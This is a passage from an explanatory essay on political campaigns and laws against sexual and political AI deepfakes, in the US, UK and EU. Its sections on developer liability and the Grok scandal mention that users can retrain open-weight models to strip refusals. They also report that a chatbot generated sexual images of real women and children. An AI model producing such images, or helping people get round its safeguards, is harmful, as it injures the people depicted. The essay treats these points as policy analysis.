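The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the best test of whether the agreement went beyond signatures. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains that the law makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image, real or AI-generated, of an identifiable adult without consent, if the publisher intends or causes harm and the image is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three for images of minors, where prosecutors have to show an intent to abuse, humiliate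 or sexually gratify. Threatening to publish is also a crime. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against those that don't.

Zweifel-Keegan reported in *TAKE IT DOWN Act the next bipartisan US federal privacy AI law* that the Senate passed the bill unanimously on 13 February 2025. The House passed it 409 to 2 on 28 April, with two Republicans voting against, and Trump signed it on 19 May.

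The TAKE IT DOWN Act had an even stranger mix of backers than the Campaign. The Senate Commerce Committee's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act List of Supporting Organizations* has 90 names, including the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which campaigns against pornography, and the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Heritage Action and Concerned Women for America, both conservative, are on the list with Public Citizen and the National Organization for Women. SAG-AFTRA and Encode Justice, two more members of the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes, also supported the Act, as did Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. The Future of Life Institute and ControlAI are not on the list, possibly because the Act does so little of what they wanted. It punishes people who publish fakes and imposes duties on platforms, but places no new obligations on the companies that build image generators.

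Congress was much more divided over a proposed ten-year moratorium on states enforcing their own AI laws than over deepfakes. About two weeks after the House's 409–2 vote, one of its committees advanced the moratorium by 29 votes to 24, over Democratic objections (IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state level AI regulation passes House committee*). On 22 May the full House passed it by 215 to 214 as part of Trump's budget bill. That vote is weak evidence of members' views on AI, because the bill also covered a large part of the Republican programme.

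Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, first agreed with Cruz to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws, then abandoned the deal and helped lead the effort to remove it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Many of the moratorium's supporters had probably just accepted defeat by then, so the vote may not show another consensus. Even Cruz, its main champion, must have voted for removal, since Thom Tillis cast the only no vote.

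Republican opponents of the proposed moratorium on state AI regulation argued that it would endanger jobs, trample on states' rights and let deepfakes spread, as The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reported. House Republicans had exempted state laws with criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. That exemption would have spared many state laws against deepfakes even if the moratorium had passed.

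Cruz wrote a law to punish people who publish sexual deepfakes, then tried to protect AI companies from state regulation. Someone who sees deepfakes as a new form of an old crime can do both without contradiction. His record is good evidence that many politicians agreed about sexual abuse, and only incidentally about AI.

### Later appeals about superintelligence

The campaigners' next causes also drew support across political lines, which is a reason to doubt that deepfakes were so unusual. By February 2026, 112 UK lawmakers had backed ControlAI's call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, compared with the 64 it claimed for deepfakes. CARE's *Parliamentarians call for AI regulation* lists among them the Conservative peer Zac Goldsmith, the former Labour defence secretary Des Browne and the bishop of Oxford. In the United States, the Future of Life Institute persuaded both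 Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, to sign its 2025 statement on superintelligence. The publicised supporters of the deepfake campaign include no two people so far apart politically. The institute's declaration of March 2026 also had conservative and progressive backers, and a related one-day assembly drew more than 650 people to Washington.

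The British totals are not directly comparable, however. ControlAI gathered its deepfake supporters within about seven months, some of them with just a quick email. It spent more than a year on superintelligence and briefed over 150 lawmakers. By one outside count, only about 35 of the 112 superintelligence supporters were MPs, compared with 41 on the deepfake list, and the rest sat in the Lords or the devolved legislatures. A general election had also changed the Commons between the two campaigns. Labour's manifesto had promised binding regulation of the leading AI companies, so Labour members who signed were asking ministers to do what they had already promised. Even so, a deepfake ban was probably easier for lawmakers to support.

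Even with those allowances, the later lists weaken some of the explanations. Superintelligence resembles no existing crime and has no victims yet, but opposition to it still drew signatures from left and right. A broad list of names therefore requires neither a similar crime nor existing victims. A text that lets people sign for their own reasons seems to draw broad support on either subject, and Bannon and Rice presumably had different reasons. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence on extinction risk presented in 2023, left even more room for different views because it proposed no measure. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it alongside academics who wanted to restrain them.

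Deepfakes stand out much more in legislation. In June 2026, a Democrat and a Republican in the House drafted a bill that would block state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A separate bipartisan bill followed in July, covering audits and transparency reports for developers of the most advanced models (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). By mid-September, St. George expected no vote on AI regulation soon (*AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, 2026).

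Familiar crimes and known victims may matter more when legislators have to define and defend an offence than when a campaigner asks for a signature. But the TAKE IT DOWN Act also required almost nothing of AI developers, and some of the largest supported it. The effect of this advantage is hard to separate from that of the other two.

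## Where the agreement ends

The TAKE IT DOWN Act left out developer liability, the part of the campaign that met the most resistance. Critics also objected to limits on political speech and, two years later, questioned ControlAI's motives.

### Developer liability

ControlAI set out its policy in full in *Combatting deepfakes* (2024), a paper by its director, Andrea Miotti, and Akash Wasil. Because victims may never find out who made a deepfake, Miotti and Wasil wanted to make deepfakes hard to produce as well as illegal. They proposed duties for each part of the supply chain:

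1. People who create or spread deepfakes would face criminal penalties, and victims could sue them.
2. Companies that develop models would be liable for negligence unless they took reasonable steps to stop the models from producing deepfakes. They would have to show that users could not easily get round the safeguards, and guarantee that the training data contained no illegal material.
3. Companies that offer models to the public would have to look for users trying to make deepfakes and cut them off. They might require verified accounts, or provide the model only through an application programming interface (API), a connection to their own servers that they can close.
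4. Companies that rent out computing power would have similar duties, modelled on the "know your customer" rules under which banks check who their clients are and report suspicious transactions.

In January 2024, more than 100 deepfakes of Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, circulated on social media to promote an investment scam. The group behind them had run another deepfake scam a few months earlier. The proposal would have required any company whose model the group was using to withdraw the group's access.

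Miotti and Wasil argued that such precautions had so far depended on goodwill. In late 2023, researchers found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a huge collection of images that developers had used to train the popular image generator Stable Diffusion. The organisation responsible withdrew the collection, but no law had required it to check the images.

The duties on computing companies look less useful. Training a model takes a great deal of computing power, but running one takes much less, and the paper acknowledges that some people run models on their own machines.

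The proposal would be hardest on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that offers a model through an API can block a user, look for patterns of misuse or fix a fault, but it can do none of this once people have their own copies. Miotti and Wasil did not call for a ban on open release, and they listed API access only as one possible measure for providers. But when they described how their law would have dealt with the fake Biden calls, they assumed that malicious users could get deepfake technology only through APIs. For that to be true, capable open-weight models would have to be taken off the market, and even then the copies already downloaded would remain in use.

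Developers who release open-weight models have good reasons to object. Outsiders can inspect and adapt these models, and can use them without sending private data to a company. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, but a skilled user with a copy can retrain it to comply. Even a careful developer's safeguards might therefore fail the open letter's test by being "too easily circumvented". Miotti and Wasil cited GPS chips as a precedent, because manufacturers must design them to stop working above certain speeds. The comparison is weak, because a chip can measure its own speed, but nothing in a photograph shows whether the woman in it has agreed to a fake nude.

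The British government also opposed broad restrictions. On 8 May 2024 the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones asked for legal liability for those who "enable the production of deepfakes with software". Viscount Camrose, a Conservative technology minister, replied that the government was not considering a ban on off-the-shelf AI software that can make deepfakes among other things, but might act against "purpose-built criminal tools" (debate republished by Parallel Parliament, 2024). Camrose avoided the harder question, since Clement-Jones had asked about liability and safety standards rather than a ban.

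A month later Matthew Feeney of the Centre for Policy Studies, a centre-right British think tank, opposed the kind of ban that ControlAI and the Campaign supported. He wanted governments to "police the content rather than the technology used to create it", as Infosecurity Magazine's *Tech Policy Expert Calls for Law Overhaul to Combat Deepfakes* reported. He argued that lawmakers had not banned the printing press or photography despite their risks, and that a ban on AI fakes would miss equally harmful fakes made by other means.

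### The Grok scandal and the laws that followed

Camrose's distinction between ordinary software and criminal tools became harder to apply around the start of 2026, when people used Grok, the chatbot on X, to make sexual images of real women and children. In a statement on 12 January, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), the government said the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works against child abuse imagery online, had reported criminal images of children as young as 11. A law against nudification tools, which are made to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, might have missed Grok because it was a general-purpose chatbot.

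At first the new Labour government kept to much the same distinction. Baroness Lloyd, its spokesperson in the Lords, said on 14 January that a planned offence would leave out general-purpose AI tools "not designed solely or principally" to make non-consensual intimate images (Parallel Parliament, *Social Media*, 2026). MLex's *UK plan to ban nudification tools might leave Grok scope unclear* (2026) reports that Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons technology committee, warned that such an offence might not cover Grok.

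The final offence has broader wording. Since 29 June, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it a crime to make, adapt or supply something "for use as a generator of purported intimate images", with a maximum sentence of three years. The test is whether a reasonable person would think that the defendant had done so, whatever the defendant claims to have intended. Miotti and Wasil had criticised an earlier British bill because toolmakers could have escaped it by denying bad intent. Defendants can still avoid conviction if they prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent non-consensual use. ControlAI had wanted a similar requirement for developers.

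It is less clear whether the offence covers general-purpose models. Two ministers wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) that it would capture all intimate image generators, including AI models. But a reasonable person would not normally think that an ordinary image generator was made for producing fake nudes just because it could produce them. A company that advertised this use, or knowingly tolerated it, would be at greater risk. The courts will have to decide which models the offence covers.

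British ministers have another way to regulate general-purpose AI. The Act creates an offence of supplying a chatbot that produces certain prohibited content, and lets ministers make regulations to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated material, according to Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*. In February the prime minister had promised that the providers of all AI chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, would have to comply with duties on illegal content (Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot*). How much developers must do will depend on the regulations.

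The European Union went further. On 7 May 2026 its negotiators provisionally agreed to add a ban to the AI Act, and the European Parliament later approved the package containing it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The European Commission had left the ban out of its original proposal of November 2025, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes. The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* traces the pressure for the ban to the Grok scandal.

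The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bars companies from marketing an AI system intended to make non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. It also bars them from marketing a system that can foreseeably and reproducibly make such material unless they have taken "reasonable and adequate" precautions. This second rule can apply to general-purpose systems, and it comes closer than any of the British or American provisions to the open letter's third demand. Suitable precautions might include cleaning the training data, training the system to refuse and filtering its output.

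The regulation is less strict about open release than Miotti and Wasil's proposal would have been. Its introductory notes say that precautions must take account of ways to get round them "without significant technical modification". That probably protects a developer if someone retrains an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, but not if a user can simply switch off a filter. If people misuse a system, the corrections its developer must make depend partly on how the system was released, and the notes specifically mention open-source releases. They don't require companies to release systems in a way that lets them withdraw access later.

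The table compares the main measures against sexual deepfakes in force or enacted by early December 2026.

| Target | United Kingdom | EU regulation of 2026 | US TAKE IT DOWN Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who make fakes of adults | Crime to create or request one | Bars deployers from using AI for this purpose | Crime to publish or threaten to publish one, but not merely to create it |
| Platforms | Removal within 48 hours of a report | No removal duty in this ban | Removal within 48 hours of a valid request |
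| Nudification tools | Crime to make or supply them | Banned | No ban |
| General-purpose image generators | Unclear, with further regulations possible | Banned if they lack reasonable safeguards | No duty on developers |

The British offences of creating or requesting a fake took effect on 6 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Data Use and Access Bill*). The British removal rule also lets courts punish executives who ignore an order from the regulator, according to Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026). The EU prohibitions have applied only since 2 December (Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*), so it is too early to tell whether they work.

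The letter's first demand, on child pornography, also made progress. The EU ban covers systems that make wholly synthetic child abuse material, and the British Act includes an offence aimed at tools for creating such images. An amendment paper from the UK Parliament shows that a member of the Lords wanted to go further and make companies assess whether their general-purpose services could produce these images.

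These laws gave the campaigners much of what they wanted on sexual images, but the Grok scandal probably did more than the campaign to bring them about. Parliament had approved the British creation offence in June 2025, but the government brought it into force only after the scandal. According to the online-safety charity SWGfL, Clement-Jones complained that ministers had been able to do so for months. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), the digital-rights network EDRi called the EU prohibitions rushed and argued that the AI Act already had a proper process for adding them.

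### Political speech

The new British and European bans on AI tools mostly concern sexual images, but the campaign also wanted to outlaw political deepfakes, which are much harder to ban without restricting legitimate speech. United States law often protects false statements about politicians, and a government that can punish misleading political videos may be tempted to punish embarrassing ones.

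The open letter's exemption for satire is easier to apply to a cartoonish video than to a realistic one. A realistic video may be an obvious joke on a comedian's page but deceive people once someone reposts it without that context.

Miotti and Wasil replied that American law already limits some speech through copyright and defamation. Copyright has an exception for fair use, including parody, and deepfake law could have similar exceptions. They also cited the Supreme Court cases *New York Times v. Sullivan* and *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell*. Under *Sullivan*, officials who sue for defamation must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

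These cases show that some restrictions are lawful, but the speakers won both. The *Sullivan* standard is much more compatible with the letter's demand to punish people who "knowingly" create harmful deepfakes than with liability for negligent developers. A company worried about negligence claims might block every realistic image of a politician, including lawful satire.

American courts have been wary of such laws. California passed two laws on election deepfakes in September 2024, soon after Christopher Kohls used AI to imitate Kamala Harris's voice in a parody campaign advertisement. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge blocked most of one law within weeks on free-speech grounds, and struck down both in August 2025. The other law, which required large platforms to block or label election deepfakes, conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts.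 In Minnesota, another judge refused in January 2025 to suspend a similar law, but did not decide whether it was constitutional.

The NO FAKES Act, a US bill, takes a different approach and would give people a right to control digital copies of their voice and appearance. The 2023 draft would have made individuals and companies liable for creating or distributing unauthorised copies, and platforms liable for hosting them. Miotti and Wasil praised this wider reach, but the liability for platforms led the Electronic Frontier Foundation to warn that lawful speech was at risk. The bill drew support from both the campaign and parts of the AI industry. SAG-AFTRA supported it, and so did OpenAI, IBM and YouTube by the time its sponsors reintroduced it in April 2025.

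In Britain, Camrose told the Lords in 2024 that several existing offences already covered deepfakes meant to influence an election, including foreign interference and knowingly sending harmful false messages. The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark their AI systems' output as artificial. Miotti and Wasil considered marking inadequate, because determined users can remove a watermark and a fake nude humiliates its subject even when labelled. The second argument is much weaker for political videos, which do harm mainly by deceiving viewers.

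### ControlAI's motives

In February 2026 Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan, published *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* on an online forum. Alfour argued that people worried about human extinction had spent a decade finding reasons not to tell politicians about it, and included ControlAI's early work in this criticism. The group had started with short campaigns, including one on deepfakes, "to get things going funding-wise", and only later raised the money to concentrate on extinction.

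Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, replied that the deepfake campaign was misleading, exaggerated the danger and relied on "extremely cherry-picked statistics". Habryka guessed that ControlAI had acted in bad faith, mostly to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign had misled anyone. Alfour wrote that deepfakes had made fraud and non-consensual pornography much easier, and that most people found such pornography abhorrent whether or not they had heard of extinction risk. Habryka had also asserted that regulating AI because of deepfakes alone would do more harm than good. Alfour asked for the argument, which Habryka had offered to make but had not yet given.

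Habryka has a point about the statistics. *Combatting deepfakes* reports a 3,000 percent rise in deepfake fraud without giving a starting number, and the figure comes from Onfido, a company that sells identity checks. The guess about motive is harder to support. Alfour's remark about funding suggests that deepfakes were not ControlAI's main concern, but the group could still have believed what it said about them.

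The paper points to mixed motives. In their conclusion, Miotti and Wasil called deepfakes one of the first clear cases in which rapid AI progress threatened individuals and society. They saw a chance to set up "guardrails and processes" that would also protect people from later threats. Some of their measures would suit that purpose. For instance, identity checks by computing companies could help a government find out who was building a dangerous AI system, and the paper cites research that recommends them partly for that reason.

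ControlAI therefore neither hid its wider aim nor made it prominent. The paper mentions extinction only in the title of earlier work by Miotti and Wasil, and the UK statement deals only with deepfakes. A legislator who read just the statement would not have known that ControlAI also hoped to prepare the way for broader controls on AI. In the same exchange, Alfour wrote that people at AI policy groups who believe in extinction risk are dishonest if they do not make it "abundantly clear". The deepfake campaign did not meet that standard, and Alfour told the critics that the passage about the campaign was an argument against running more like it.
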